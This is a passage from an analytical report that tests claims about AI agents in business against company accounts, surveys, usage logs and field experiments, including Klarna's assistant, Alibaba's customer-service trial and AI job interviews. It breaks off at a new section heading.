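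It's also unclear whether the saving is net of the assistant's cost. Klarna pays for the model and for the engineers who maintain the system, and some of this may appear in the accounts under technology instead of customer service. Technology and product development costs rose from $444 million in 2024 to $486 million in 2025. Klarna attributes recent growth in this spending to engineering capacity and its core platform, and doesn't report the assistant's cost separately in its accounts.

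### What accounts and headcount can corroborate

The later figures in the following table come from Klarna's *Form 6-K* (2026), a filing with the US securities regulator. The earlier ones come from the company's share prospectus, as reported by Fintech Takes (2025), a financial technology newsletter, and Banking Dive (2025). Klarna's assistant went live at the start of 2024.

| Year | Customer service and operations cost | Share of revenue | Klarna employees at year end |
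|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $287 million | about 15% | 5,527 |
| 2023 | $240 million | 10.5% | 4,352 |
| 2024 | $203 million | 7.2% | 3,422 |
| 2025 | $207 million | 5.9% | about 2,800 |

Serving customers clearly became cheaper for Klarna. Between 2023 and 2025 its revenue grew by 54% while its service costs fell by 14%. Those costs fell by $37 million from 2023 to 2024, close to the $40 million that Klarna had forecast, although the forecast was relative to a budget rather than to the previous year.

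However, costs were already falling. Fintech Takes pointed out that they fell by $47 million in the year before the assistant launched and by $37 million in the year after. AI may have contributed to the earlier drop too, since Siemiatkowski told CBS News that Klarna's service staff had used an AI "co-pilot" before the assistant went live. But that would be evidence that AI helped staff do their work, while Klarna claims that the assistant does the work in their place.

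How much the company saved in 2025 depends on what would have happened otherwise. Here are three possible counterfactuals, all calculated from the table and Klarna's revenue:

- If service costs had stayed at their 2023 level, Klarna would have spent $240 million, so it saved $33 million.
- If they had grown in line with revenue since 2023, it would have spent $370 million, so it saved $163 million.
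- If they had kept falling by 16% a year, as they did in 2023, it would have spent $168 million, so it actually overspent by $39 million.

None of these is obviously right. Revenue is a poor proxy for the number of customers who need help, and a company can't cut 16% a year forever. But Klarna's $60 million is well inside the range, so a reader can't confirm or refute it from the accounts. Even a correct total would include savings unrelated to the assistant, such as those from cheaper suppliers or a less confusing app.

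Quarterly comparisons are even easier to misread. CX Dive compared the $60 million claim with a 19% rise in service costs, from $42 million to $50 million, between the third quarters of 2024 and 2025. But active users grew by 32%, so the cost per user fell by about a tenth. In the fourth quarter, costs either rose or fell depending on the definition. Klarna's headline table, which excludes restructuring costs and share-based pay, shows a 10% rise, from $46 million to $51 million. With those included, costs fell from $54 million to $52 million.

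The term "operating expenses" also needs checking. Klarna announced in February 2026 that its operating expenses had fallen by 8% since the end of 2022 while revenue doubled. That figure excludes payment processing, credit losses and funding costs, among other things. In Klarna's statement of profit or loss, operating expenses rose from $2.6 billion in 2023 to $3.7 billion in 2025, mainly because of those three items. The narrower measure is more relevant for judging office productivity, but it doesn't show that Klarna as a whole became cheaper to run.

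#### Cost per transaction

Klarna says its service costs per transaction fell 40%, from $0.32 in the first quarter of 2023 to $0.19 in the first quarter of 2025. This is one of its better claims because outsiders can partly check it. Klarna spent $51 million on customer service and operations in the first quarter of 2025. Dividing that by $0.19 gives 268 million transactions, or about 3 million a day, which is consistent with the 3.4 million a day that Klarna reported a year later.

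The claimed figure is the same accounting line divided by a different number, so it isn't independent evidence about the assistant. The comparison also starts about a year before the assistant launched. And transactions can grow faster than requests for help. Klarna has been persuading customers to use its payment card for everyday spending, and by the end of 2025 the card accounted for 15% of transactions. A customer who starts buying lunch with the card adds perhaps 200 transactions a year and very few questions, so the cost per transaction falls even if each question costs as much to answer as before.

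#### Headcount

Klarna's shrinking workforce, often cited alongside the assistant, can't be used to confirm the 853 jobs, because the people who used to do that work were never on Klarna's payroll. Revenue per employee, which reached $1.24 million in 2025, can't confirm them either, because it would stay the same if Klarna replaced all its outsourced workers with software or rehired them through a supplier.

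Headcount does support a different claim, that Klarna runs a larger business with about half as many employees. In the prospectus, Klarna attributed the reduction to its use of AI and to a strategic decision to cut headcount. But the company had stopped hiring in late 2023, so its headcount would have fallen as people left, whether or not AI took over their work.

Siemiatkowski's forecast for 2030 has a similar problem. Fortune reported that he told a podcast Klarna would shrink from 3,000 employees to fewer than 2,000, with about 20% leaving each year. At that rate, Klarna would fall below 2,000 in two years if it replaced no one. It could therefore hire many people and still meet the forecast, and meeting it would mostly reflect how many departing employees Klarna chose to replace.

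#### What an audit adds

The 2025 figures in the February filing were unaudited. A week later, the group's Swedish holding company signed off Klarna's *Annual Report 2025*, which includes an auditor's report. An auditor can check that Klarna paid its suppliers the sums in its books, but there are no invoices for what it would have paid them without the assistant. The audit is therefore a good reason to trust the reported cost of customer service, but it does not by itself support the claimed saving.

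### Whether Klarna reversed course in 2025

Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, considers Klarna's return to human staff a reversal. She told CX Dive that the company had "overpivoted" towards cutting costs and was "almost the poster child for bad AI deployment". She said customers had complained of generic answers and an agent that couldn't handle complicated questions. She also wondered how much the company had shaped its account of the savings to help its share listing.

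There is a good case that Klarna only adjusted its approach. Siemiatkowski had already told CBS News in 2024 that people should still have the option to speak to a human, so his promise of that option in May 2025 was not new. The assistant continued to handle two thirds of inquiries. Klarna recruited for what he called an "Uber type" workforce, and on the November call he said that the company had no plans to increase operating spending and that hiring wasn't the right approach.

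The accounts support the second view on the amount of work. If Klarna had handed much of the assistant's work back to people, its service costs should have risen by much more than 2% in 2025, when revenue grew by 25%. Leggett's criticism is stronger on quality. Klarna had claimed since the first month that customers were as satisfied with the assistant as with people, and it kept claiming this after admitting that quality had suffered.

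Both statements could be true, because an average satisfaction score can stay level while the minority of customers with difficult problems get worse service. If the assistant gets the easy questions, its customers should be happier than those who take hard ones to a person, so equal scores might mean that the assistant does worse on comparable questions. A field experiment like the one at Alibaba avoids this problem.

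### Questions for any company case study

Klarna has published more than most companies, but readers still need to do a fair amount of arithmetic to work out what its numbers could mean. Many case studies come without accounts to compare them with. For example, Salesforce, which sells the agent it was describing, claims that the agent resolved 70% of inquiries on the company's own help site, but the claim doesn't include the cost. Readers can find most of the gaps by asking four questions.

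- **Who selected the case?** A vendor with thousands of customers can always find one with excellent results. Ask for the median customer's figure, and for the names of some that stopped using the product. If the company is describing its own operation, ask which measures it has stopped reporting since the first announcement.
- **What period does it cover?** Get the start and end dates for every number, including savings, and find out whether anyone has measured again since launch. A first month may include unusual attention from engineers, and it is too short to reveal customers who leave.
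- **What was the comparison?** A saving might be relative to last year, to a budget or to a guess about growth. Ask for costs from at least two years before the agent arrived, so that an existing decline is visible. For a full-time equivalent, ask how many minutes of human work the company assumed per task, and whether it took them from the same kind of task that the agent now does.
- **Did the company report quality beside cost?** The two should cover the same conversations over the same months. Ask for repeat contacts and satisfaction broken down by type of question, with the difficult ones shown separately, and for how often a person had to correct the agent's work.

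## What surveys and usage data show about agents in use

Surveys reach hundreds or thousands of companies and usage logs cover millions of sessions, so both show what is typical better than a case study does. A survey can show how many organisations use AI agents, how they set them up and whether people think they benefit, but not how well the agents perform, because many respondents have never measured that.

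### How the sample and the question decide the headline

*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a US Census Bureau working paper from 2026, puts the share of American firms using AI in a business function at 18%, for the period from November 2025 to January 2026. Weighted by employment, the share is 32%. The 18% counts a bakery and a bank equally, whereas the 32% counts each firm in proportion to its staff. (It doesn't mean that 32% of workers use AI.)

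Survey results depend just as much on how the question is worded. The Federal Reserve (2026) notes that the Census Bureau used to ask whether firms used AI in "producing goods or services", and in November 2025 began asking about "any of its business functions". A furniture maker that used AI only to write advertisements could reasonably have answered no in October and yes in December. Any chart that spans the change therefore combines changes in adoption with the effect of the new wording.

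Other surveys produce much higher numbers. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI* (2026) and found that 69% of firms actively use AI. In *L’IA s’installe dans les entreprises françaises* (2026), Genre and Parpais report that 67% of French firms use generative AI, mostly in limited or experimental ways, based on a Banque de France survey that left out firms with fewer than 20 employees. According to the Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore, a European Central Bank (ECB) survey found that 70% of euro-area firms used AI in late 2025 but only 7% used it intensively.

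None of these figures separates agents from chatbots, so a firm whose staff paste emails into ChatGPT may count as a user. The consulting firm Deloitte did ask about agents. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) cites its finding that 74% of companies expected to use them at least moderately within two years, while 21% had a mature system for governing them. The 74% is a projection, but a US Bureau of Economic Analysis paper described by TechInformed found that firms have become good at predicting their own AI use over shorter periods: in late 2025 just over 20% of American firms expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were. The paper also found that early adopters' reasons for using AI did not consistently match what later happened in their industries.

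### Measuring Agents in Production

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026), first released in December 2025, is based on 20 in-depth interviews with people who build agents and an online survey of 306 such practitioners. The main results cover only the 86 survey respondents who described a system in production or a pilot. The interviewed teams' agents did work such as processing insurance claims, answering HR requests and diagnosing failures in computer systems.

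In the survey, 68% of the deployed agents ran for at most 10 steps before a person intervened, and 47% ran for fewer than 5. If each action counts as a step, a refund that needs an identity check, an account lookup, a parcel lookup, a payment and a reply would take five steps.

The other headline result is that 74% of teams use human evaluation, meaning that experts, operators or users check whether the output is correct. The original claim that they depend "primarily" on these checks is a little strong. Teams could select several methods, and 52% also selected a language model as judge, so the 74% doesn't measure how many rely on human checks most.

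#### Why the teams limit autonomy

Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams had set the order of tasks in advance. One insurance agent always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. It chooses only how to complete each step. Many of these products would fall near the border between agents and workflows as Anthropic defines them. Only one team let its agent explore without such constraints, and it did so in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system where mistakes do no damage.

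Pan and colleagues' explanation is that teams can't yet get reliable behaviour from the model alone, so they get it by restricting what the model may do. Several problems contribute:

- Errors become more common as tasks get more complex, especially when an agent has to combine different types of data.
- Mistakes can take a long time to surface. A coding agent's work can be compiled and tested in minutes, but an insurance agent's error may appear only when a patient's approval is delayed or the company loses money.
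- Older company systems have security and compliance rules that limit what an agent can touch.
- Agents don't plan the same way every time, and long runs are slow, so teams cap the number of steps.

Six teams therefore allow their agents only to read information. In one case the agent investigates a system failure, writes a bug report and proposes a plan, which an engineer carries out.

The paper suggests that human oversight may last as a deliberate design choice, but it may also reflect the models available at the time. The data was collected between April and November 2025, when the interviewed teams were using models such as Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3. A team with a 2026 model might allow many more steps. In the full survey, prototypes ran for more steps than deployed agents did. The paper attributes this to teams tightening control before launch, but another possible explanation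 is that the most ambitious prototypes never launch.

#### How far the percentages can be trusted

Pan and colleagues recruited respondents through Berkeley events, an online course and professional networks, and every question was optional. Sixty people answered the question about steps, but only 31 answered the one about evaluation, so the 74% represents 23 teams. Even if those 31 had been a random sample, the true share could plausibly be from 57% to 86%. The researchers warn against treating their results as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. I would put more weight on the interviews, which explain why teams made these choices.

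The study also excludes abandoned projects by design. Among practitioners who had evaluated an alternative, 83% preferred their agent, but all of these agents had already reached at least the pilot stage. Only 39% had explicitly compared the agent with existing software or human work. Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had no benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with known answers), so the study could not collect benchmark results from them.

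### The claim that 95% of pilots fail

In August 2025 the press reported that, according to MIT, 95% of companies' generative AI pilots had failed or brought no return. The source was *The GenAI Divide*, by Challapally, Pease, Raskar and Chari. It came from NANDA, a project that grew out of the MIT Media Lab and develops technical standards for AI agents.

The 95% figure counts every organisation that had not successfully put a custom AI tool (one built or bought for a specific business task) into use. According to the podcast host Robert Wiblin (2026), 60% of the organisations had investigated such tools, 20% had piloted one and 5% had successfully put one into use. Most of the "failures" had therefore never run a pilot. Among the organisations that had, the success rate was 25% (5 out of every 20).

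Raynovich (2025), in *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study*, objects that the report never makes clear whether the 5% is a share of all organisations or only of those with pilots. It is probably a share of all organisations. Wiblin infers that the figures come from the report's 52 interviews, which would mean that about 10 organisations had run a pilot. Five per cent of 10 is half an organisation, while 5% of 52 is two or three.

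That makes the corrected figure nearly as fragile as the original. If three of 10 pilots succeeded, a standard 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 11% to 60%. (Wiblin says that Fortune, whose story made the report famous, gave the sample as 150 interviews and 350 surveyed employees. The report had 52 and 153.)

"No return" is also wrong, because the report would count a tool that broke even or saved a modest amount as a failure. Kevin Werbach, a Wharton business school professor whom Raynovich quotes, found that a successful tool had to cause "a marked and sustained productivity and/or P&L impact" (P&L is profit and loss). Wiblin adds that the impact had to come within six months. Werbach could find no further support for the 95% figure and called on the project to release its data or retract the report.

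Both critics also point to the authors' interests. The report concluded that AI tools were failing because they lacked memory and couldn't adapt. It recommended agent frameworks as the remedy and named NANDA as a promising one. According to Wiblin, all four authors were working on agent technology. That is a reason to want the data behind their numbers, though it doesn't make the numbers false.

The critics also overreach in places. Raynovich cites his firm's database of more than 130 successful projects, though he partly concedes that a database built from successes can't be used to calculate a failure rate. Wiblin says a quarter of custom applications "rapidly turn a profit", but applications could qualify with a productivity gain alone.

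Some of the report's findings are still useful. General-purpose tools such as ChatGPT did far better than custom ones, with 40% of organisations implementing them successfully, and the gap is wide enough that it could well be real despite the small sample. Staff at over 90% of the companies regularly used AI for work. The main reported obstacle to moving beyond a pilot was an unwillingness to adopt new tools, which is a problem with organisations more than with models. But the projects ran on 2024 models and many weren't agents, so a buyer can't use the report to estimate how often agents fail in 2026. Gartner's forecast of cancelled agent projects doesn't measure that failure rate either.

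Two months later, a Wharton report found that 75% of enterprises already had a positive return on generative AI. *Why You Can't Trust Most AI Studies* (Romero, 2025) compares the two headlines. They conflict less than they appear to, because a company with a small positive return could count towards both Wharton's 75% and NANDA's 95%.

### Work that has moved from colleagues to AI

*One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, used a much better sample. In July 2026, Epoch AI and the polling firm Ipsos surveyed 1,106 employed American adults from a panel that Ipsos recruits by drawing addresses at random. The survey covered ten common work tasks. Twenty per cent of workers said AI now does all or nearly all of at least one task that they or their team used to hand to a coworker or contractor.

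These were the three tasks that workers most often said had moved:

| Task | Workers doing this task who use AI for it | All workers who say AI took it over from a person |
|---|---|---|
| Analysing data | 46% | 7.1% |
| Reading work documents | 39% | 5.7% |
| Maintaining records | 25% | 5.3% |

Of workers who design computer systems or software, 57% used AI for that task, the highest share among the ten tasks. The share for whom AI did most or all of the task was also highest here, at 10%, compared with less than 7% for each of the other nine.

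That last result is hard to reconcile with the table, where 7.1% of all workers, a group that includes those who never analyse data, say AI has taken over nearly all of some data analysis. Perhaps these workers were thinking of work their team used to send out and they never did themselves. Some may also have answered the question about delegation loosely, in which case the headline 20% is somewhat too high. The 20% is a share of workers, not of work. Epoch AI cautions that a task moving to AI doesn't necessarily mean that a worker was displaced.

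The survey covered AI in general, not just agents. People remained heavily involved. Workers used only 6% of outputs unchanged and another 60% after minor edits, and they largely reworked or redid 5%. Light editing might mean that the output was good or that nobody read it closely.

Workers reported saving time in 37% of cases where AI did part of a task and in 53% of cases where it did most or all of it. About one in six AI-assisted tasks took longer than before. These figures are based on the workers' own impressions, and software developers have been wrong about whether AI made them faster or slower.

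Executives report smaller gains from AI than workers do. In ECB research reported in Cyprus Mail's *AI saves workers three hours a week, according to the study* (2026), 52% of workers used AI on the job, and the median user reported saving three hours a week, about 8% of a full working week. Yet nine in ten of the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues reported no effect on productivity or employment at their firms over the previous three years, and on average they expected a productivity gain of 1.4% over the next three. The surveys cover different countries and dates, and the time workers report saving doesn't necessarily increase what their firms produce.

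### What sellers can see in their logs

Usage logs record what people did, so they don't depend on memory or on a respondent's wish to seem up to date. But AI companies hold the logs and choose what to publish. OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025), for example, draws on the company's own usage data and reports more than a million business customers. That figure shows how widely OpenAI's products have been adopted, but not whether the customers' agents completed any tasks.

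Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) is more informative. It measures how long each turn lasts in the company's coding agent, Claude Code, from when the agent starts working to when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The headline figure was the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds. It rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat after mid-January.

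A longer turn doesn't always mean a better agent, because a faster model finishes the same work sooner and one that makes mistakes may take longer. METR, an independent evaluator, gave Claude Opus 4.5 a time horizon of nearly five hours, but that figure measures how long the tasks take people, so it can't be compared directly with the agent's running time.

Anthropic also tracked how people supervise the agent. By default, Claude Code asks for approval before each action, but users can turn this off. New users turned it off in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. Anthropic interprets this to mean that people stop checking every action and instead watch for problems, which is plausible. Users most often interrupted to supply missing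 technical context or a correction. On complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it.

An uninterrupted turn isn't necessarily a success, however, because the user may have thrown the result away. A later Anthropic study of about 400,000 sessions, running to April 2026, reports that Claude Code users average 20 hours a week with the tool. That is good evidence that they find it useful, but it doesn't show how much of the output they keep.

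Anthropic sees only individual tool calls from agents that other companies have built on its models. It had Claude classify a sample of nearly a million of these calls. About 73% appeared to involve a person in some way, and 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Nearly half were for software engineering, while customer service and sales each accounted for no more than a few per cent. Agents that make many calls are overrepresented, so these percentages are not shares of agents or customers. Anthropic also can't see what happens after the output leaves its system, so a person may be reviewing the work of an agent that looks autonomous in the logs.

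Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them, but it sells the models and benefits if customers agree. Pan and colleagues' interviews suggest a less flattering reason for the gap. Teams may limit an agent's autonomy because they can't tell quickly enough when it is wrong.

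## Field experiments in customer service and recruitment

Surveys and usage logs can show that people use an AI agent heavily, but a field experiment can estimate what would have happened without it. On average, random assignment gives the groups with and without the agent the same case difficulty, staff skill and workload. If their results differ by more than chance would explain, the agent is the likely reason.

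A control group without the assistant would have shown how much Klarna's service costs were falling anyway. The staff in that group would also have answered the easy questions, which would have made the satisfaction scores comparable.

An experiment in a working business is therefore the strongest evidence of what an AI product achieves in practice, but it covers only one product in one firm over one period. The measured effect also depends on what the control group was doing.

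Many of the best-known experiments are also about AI that assists people. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, found that support staff resolved 15% more issues an hour with an AI assistant, which the company had introduced in stages. On a platform built for research, Ju and Aral (2025) randomly assigned 2,234 people to work with either a person or an AI agent, and the human-AI teams made 50% more advertisements per worker. Because people worked with the AI in both studies, neither shows how an agent performs when a business gives it the work to do alone.

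### How difference-in-differences works

The best evidence on delegated customer service comes from Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company. Its analysis uses a method called difference-in-differences, which measures how much each group changed and then subtracts one change from the other:

Effect = (treated group after − treated group before) − (control group after − control group before)

In symbols, with Ȳ for a group's average result, T for treated and C for control:

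δ = (Ȳ_T,after − Ȳ_T,before) − (Ȳ_C,after − Ȳ_C,before)

Suppose that chats in the treated group lasted 480 seconds on average before the agent arrived and 430 afterwards, while those in the control group went from 478 to 460. The treated group improved by 50 seconds, but the control group improved by 18 seconds without an agent, so the estimated effect is 32 seconds. (These numbers are invented.)

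Researchers often use this method when the groups weren't randomly assigned. They then have to assume that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the agent, which can easily be false. Random assignment makes that assumption credible. Subtracting the "before" results still helps, because groups drawn at random from a few hundred workers can differ somewhat by chance.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, use a regression that does the same thing for each worker i on each day t:

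Y_it = β₀ + β₁Treat_it + θ_i + μ_t + W_i,t−1 + ε_it

Y is the result, such as the average customer rating. Treat is 1 if the worker has the agent that day and 0 otherwise, and β₁ is the estimated effect of the agent. θ accounts for whatever is constant about a worker, μ for whatever affected everyone on a given day, and W for the worker's customers and workload the day before. ε is unexplained variation.

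### The Alibaba experiment

Alibaba ran the experiment in August 2024 on Taobao, its main online marketplace, and the paper appeared in May 2026. The company randomly assigned 302 customer service workers to get the agent and 345 to work without it. Nobody had the agent for the first 14 days of the month, and the 302 workers had it for the next 17. The 647 workers handled or supervised 680,676 chats.

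A customer first dealt with an older, rule-based chatbot. If the chatbot failed, Alibaba's software classified the chat as eligible or ineligible for the agent. Eligible chats, which were about standardised problems, made up 5.8% of the total. The agent, built on a large language model, worked out the likely problem from the customer's order and earlier chats, asked clarifying questions, and applied Alibaba's standard procedures.

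Each of these chats also had a human supervisor, who was usually busy with other chats. One program monitored the chats for signs of frustration and another for requests the agent couldn't handle. Either could transfer the chat to the supervisor, who could also step in unprompted. In the control group, people handled the eligible chats from the start.

| Chats | Length | Repeat contacts within 7 days | Rating (1 to 5) |
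|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible for the agent (5.8%) | −16.8% | +2.3 points, not significant | −0.412 |
| Other chats (94.2%) | −1.8% | +0.2 points, not significant | +0.091 |
| All chats | −3.2% | +0.3 points, not significant | +0.055, not significant |

The agent made eligible chats faster but lowered customer ratings by 0.412 points, a large fall given the average rating of 3.57.

The agent may well have caused a few more customers to come back with the same problem, although the analysis by day found no statistically significant change in repeat contacts. Its 95% confidence interval for eligible chats runs from a fall of about half a percentage point to a rise of about 5 points. When Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis by hour, they found a statistically significant rise of 2.5 points.

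The small improvement in the other chats is surprising because the agent didn't work on them. Treated workers handled as many chats at once as before, but they switched away from ineligible chats less often. Wang and colleagues conclude that the agent freed up attention for the harder cases. Pay may also have encouraged workers to focus on ineligible chats, since the paper describes a bonus for quality on those chats, while pay for eligible ones depended on volume.

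More than half of the overall time saving seems to have come indirectly, from chats that people handled themselves. These chats contributed about 1.7 percentage points (94.2% of 1.8%), while eligible chats contributed roughly 1 point (5.8% of 16.8%). A company that replaced those people with the agent would lose this indirect saving.

The control group probably had AI help too. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier Alibaba trial that randomly assigned a generative AI assistant to some of 5,940 new Taobao workers. Alibaba gave the assistant to all its service workers in February 2024, the day after that trial ended. If they still had it in August, the later experiment compared delegating work to AI with having AI assist workers, which is the choice many buyers now face.

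### How the supervised chats ended

Wang and colleagues sorted 11,069 chats that the agent had started under supervision by how they ended. They compared each with a similar chat that a control worker had handled alone:

| How the chat ended | Share | Length, as reported | Length, converted | Repeat contacts | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical escalation: the request was beyond the agent | 44.1% | +19.1% | +21% | +0.4 points, not significant | −0.007, not significant |
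| Emotional escalation: the software detected frustration or doubt | 8.6% | +40.8% | +50% | +6.0 points | −0.928 |
| The supervisor took over unprompted | 12.3% | +9.5% | +10% | −3.2 points, weak evidence | −0.524 |
| The agent finished alone | 35.0% | −64.6% | −48% | −0.6 points, not significant | −0.858 |

The table has two columns for length because the paper analyses the logarithm of each chat's duration and reads the coefficient as a percentage. That shortcut is accurate for small changes but not for large ones. A coefficient of −0.646 means that the new length is e^−0.646, or 52%, of the old one. The agent therefore cut the length of these chats by about half, not by almost two thirds. (The same correction turns the 16.8% for all eligible chats into 15.5%.)

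Technical escalations took longer, because the customer dealt with the AI agent and then a person, but ratings and repeat contacts were about the same as in the matched chats.

Emotional escalations went badly on every measure. Wang and colleagues found that workers who took over these chats sent fewer messages, asked fewer questions and offered weaker solutions than in other escalations. They suggest that workers gave up on customers who seemed impossible to win back. The software also tended to flag these chats late, when less was left to say, which may explain some of the drop in messages. Supervisors who stepped in unprompted did so earlier, and their customers were less unhappy.

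The most awkward result is that customers rated chats the agent finished alone 0.858 points lower, a drop almost as large as for emotional escalations, yet came back no more often. Wang and colleagues attribute the low ratings to the agent's communication style, because the problems seem to have stayed solved. That is plausible, but some customers may not have come back because they gave up.

#### What the matching can't fix

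The experiment randomised which workers got the agent, but not which chats escalated. The researchers therefore calculated the figures for the four endings by matching chats on characteristics such as the type of problem, the customer's history, the worker's record, and the tone and urgency of the first message.

Chats that open with the same words can still differ. Suppose some customers lose their temper with whoever answers. When the agent answers, their chats are put in the emotional group and compared with the average control chat that opened the same way, so the agent appears to cause more harm in that group than it did. For chats the agent finished alone, the comparison makes the agent look better than it should, because these chats were probably easier from the start. Payment queries made up 73% of them, against about 7% of all chats in the study. Easier chats may therefore explain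 some of the time saving, and they make the low ratings more striking.

The randomised results provide a partial check on the matched figures. The average of the four matched rating effects, weighted by their shares, is a fall of about 0.45 points, close to the randomised estimate of 0.412. But the same average for repeat contacts is almost zero, compared with 2.3 points in the randomised analysis. The matched figures may therefore be missing some customers who had to get in touch again.

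#### From 35% to 2%

A company selling this agent could truthfully advertise that it completed 35% of its chats with no handover. But only 5.8% of chats were eligible, so the agent finished about 2% of all the chats in the study's queue alone:

0.058 × 0.350 ≈ 0.020

Out of 1,000 chats, 58 would go to the agent and it would finish 20, with a person responsible for watching them. Eligible chats were "less than 10 percent" of volume at the time, according to the paper, so even at that ceiling the agent would finish less than 3.5% of all chats. A finished chat may also not have solved the customer's problem. Across the whole study, 43% of chats led to a repeat contact within a week. If that rate applied to the agent's 20, about 11 would not have led to one.

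The 2% depended as much on what Alibaba let the agent handle in 2024 as on what the agent could do. A 2026 model would probably be eligible for more chats and finish more of them, but we can't estimate how many from this experiment. It covered one firm for 17 days, and one of the paper's five authors works for Alibaba. Customers rated only 17% of chats. That share was similar in both groups, which makes the comparison more reliable, but customers who left no rating may feel differently.

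### AI job interviewers

The experiment most favourable to agents comes from recruitment. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, worked with PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment firm owned by the outsourcing company Teleperformance. PSG was hiring entry-level customer service staff in the Philippines, and between March and June 2025 it randomly assigned 67,056 eligible applications to three groups:

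- In the first group, with 40,103 applications, an AI voice agent conducted the interview by phone.
- A human recruiter interviewed the second group, with 13,557 applications.
- Applicants in the third group, with 13,396 applications, could choose.

The agent told applicants at the start that it was an AI. It followed the same interview guide as the recruiters, with up to 14 topics and follow-up questions that depended on the answers. Applicants then took a standardised test of language and analytical skills.

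A human recruiter made every hiring decision based on the recording, the transcript and the test scores, regardless of who had done the interview. The experiment therefore tested whether an agent could collect information for a hiring decision, not whether it could make the decision.

| Outcome, as a share of all applications | AI interviewer | Human interviewer | Relative difference |
|---|---|---|---|
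| Received a job offer | 9.73% | 8.70% | +12% |
| Started the job | 6.62% | 5.63% | +18% |
| Still employed after one month | 5.42% | 4.62% | +17% |

These are simple comparisons between randomised groups, with no matching. They include the agent's failures, which were common. In the transcripts, 5% of its interviews ended because the applicant didn't want to talk to an AI, and 7% had technical problems. Most of PSG's recruiters had expected the agent to do no better than people.

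The paper found that, among people who accepted an offer, those interviewed by AI were 6% more likely to be employed after 30 days than those interviewed by humans. That figure includes people who never started the job, but Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* applies it only to those who did. Among people who started, 2,172 of 2,653 in the AI group (82%) and 626 of 763 in the human group (82%) were still employed after a month. The agent led to more people starting work, but those who started were no more likely to stay for a month.

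That is still a good result for PSG. Per 1,000 applications, the AI group had about 10 more offers, 10 more starts and 8 more people in work a month later. If a lenient interviewer had raised the number of offers by letting weaker applicants through, more of the new recruits should have dropped out.

#### Why the agent may have done better

Jabarian and Henkel attribute this result to the agent gathering more useful information. Its median interview covered nine topics, compared with five for the recruiters. Recruiters were much more likely to cut an interview short when an applicant seemed unsuitable, for instance because of a long commute. This saves time but may lose some people who would have been hired.

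Part of the effect could also come from separating the interview from the assessment. In the human group, recruiters assessed people they had interviewed themselves, while in the AI group they assessed applicants they had never spoken to, knowing that an AI had asked the questions. They gave the applicants in the AI group higher interview scores, mainly by awarding more medium scores and fewer low ones, and put more weight on the language test. A firm could also separate the two tasks by using two people, although it would cost more.

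The agent also shifted some human work from interviewing to reviewing. eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that recruiters took about twice as long to review the agent's interviews as those led by people. The time saved is therefore the 10 to 20 minutes that a full interview takes, minus the extra review time.

#### Applicants' reactions and the limits of the study

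Applicants in the two groups were about equally willing to recommend the firm, but only 14% of those invited completed the survey. In the third group, 78% chose the agent. The agent itself called applicants who hadn't decided, explained how it worked and asked them to choose, so the offer wasn't quite neutral. Those who picked the agent had lower test scores on average, so letting people choose also changes who gets which interview.

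In a later revision, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) add that the people hired after AI interviews were no less productive. The evidence for this is weaker than for the other results. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of research on AI in recruitment, notes that only some of the hires had performance records and that the three productivity measures covered different sets of workers. It also cautions against extending the findings to autonomous selection or to other occupations.

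The researchers registered the experiment in advance, and PSG had no role in the analysis. After the study ended, Jabarian took an unpaid post as PSG's chief AI economist and renewed a research partnership with the firm for five years. The post and the renewal give him an interest in the relationship, but both came after the data were collected.

In another trial, reported in *Better Together* (2025), researchers invited all 4,323 applicants for four real jobs to an AI interview, and 1,108 (26%) completed it. The researchers then randomised which recruiters saw the AI's report. Any benefit measured this way applies to the quarter of applicants who were willing to spend 30 to 40 minutes on an AI interview.

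### Debt collection and online sales

An agent that asks questions well may still be bad at getting people to do something they would rather avoid. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied phone calls to borrowers who had missed a payment, partly through a randomised experiment. AI callers were substantially less effective than people. Having people take over six days after the missed payment closed much of the gap but, as at Alibaba, not all of it. A year later, borrowers whom the AI had called first had repaid 1% less of the original late payment, and they were more likely to miss later ones. The paper dates from March 2025, so newer voice agents may do better.

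This case also shows why the length of a trial matters. A company that measured only the cost per call, or stopped counting after a month, would have missed the lost repayments. The Alibaba experiment followed people for a week, and the PSG experiment for a month.

In sales experiments, the measured effect of AI depends heavily on what the control group gets. Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Sales Productivity*, report seven randomised trials at a large cross-border online retailer in 2023 and 2024. The biggest gain, a 16.3% rise in sales, came from a chatbot that answered customers' questions before they bought. But customers in the control group had no live help before buying, so the trial doesn't show whether the chatbot sells as well as a person.

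Most of the other six trials tested text generation or translation, not agents. AI-written product descriptions and better handling of search queries raised sales by about 2% to 3%, and the two advertising uses had no detectable effect. Managers had picked the uses they thought most promising, so average gains elsewhere in the business could be smaller. One author worked for the retailer, and two others consulted for it during the project, paid or unpaid.

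#### A vendor's trial on 100 websites

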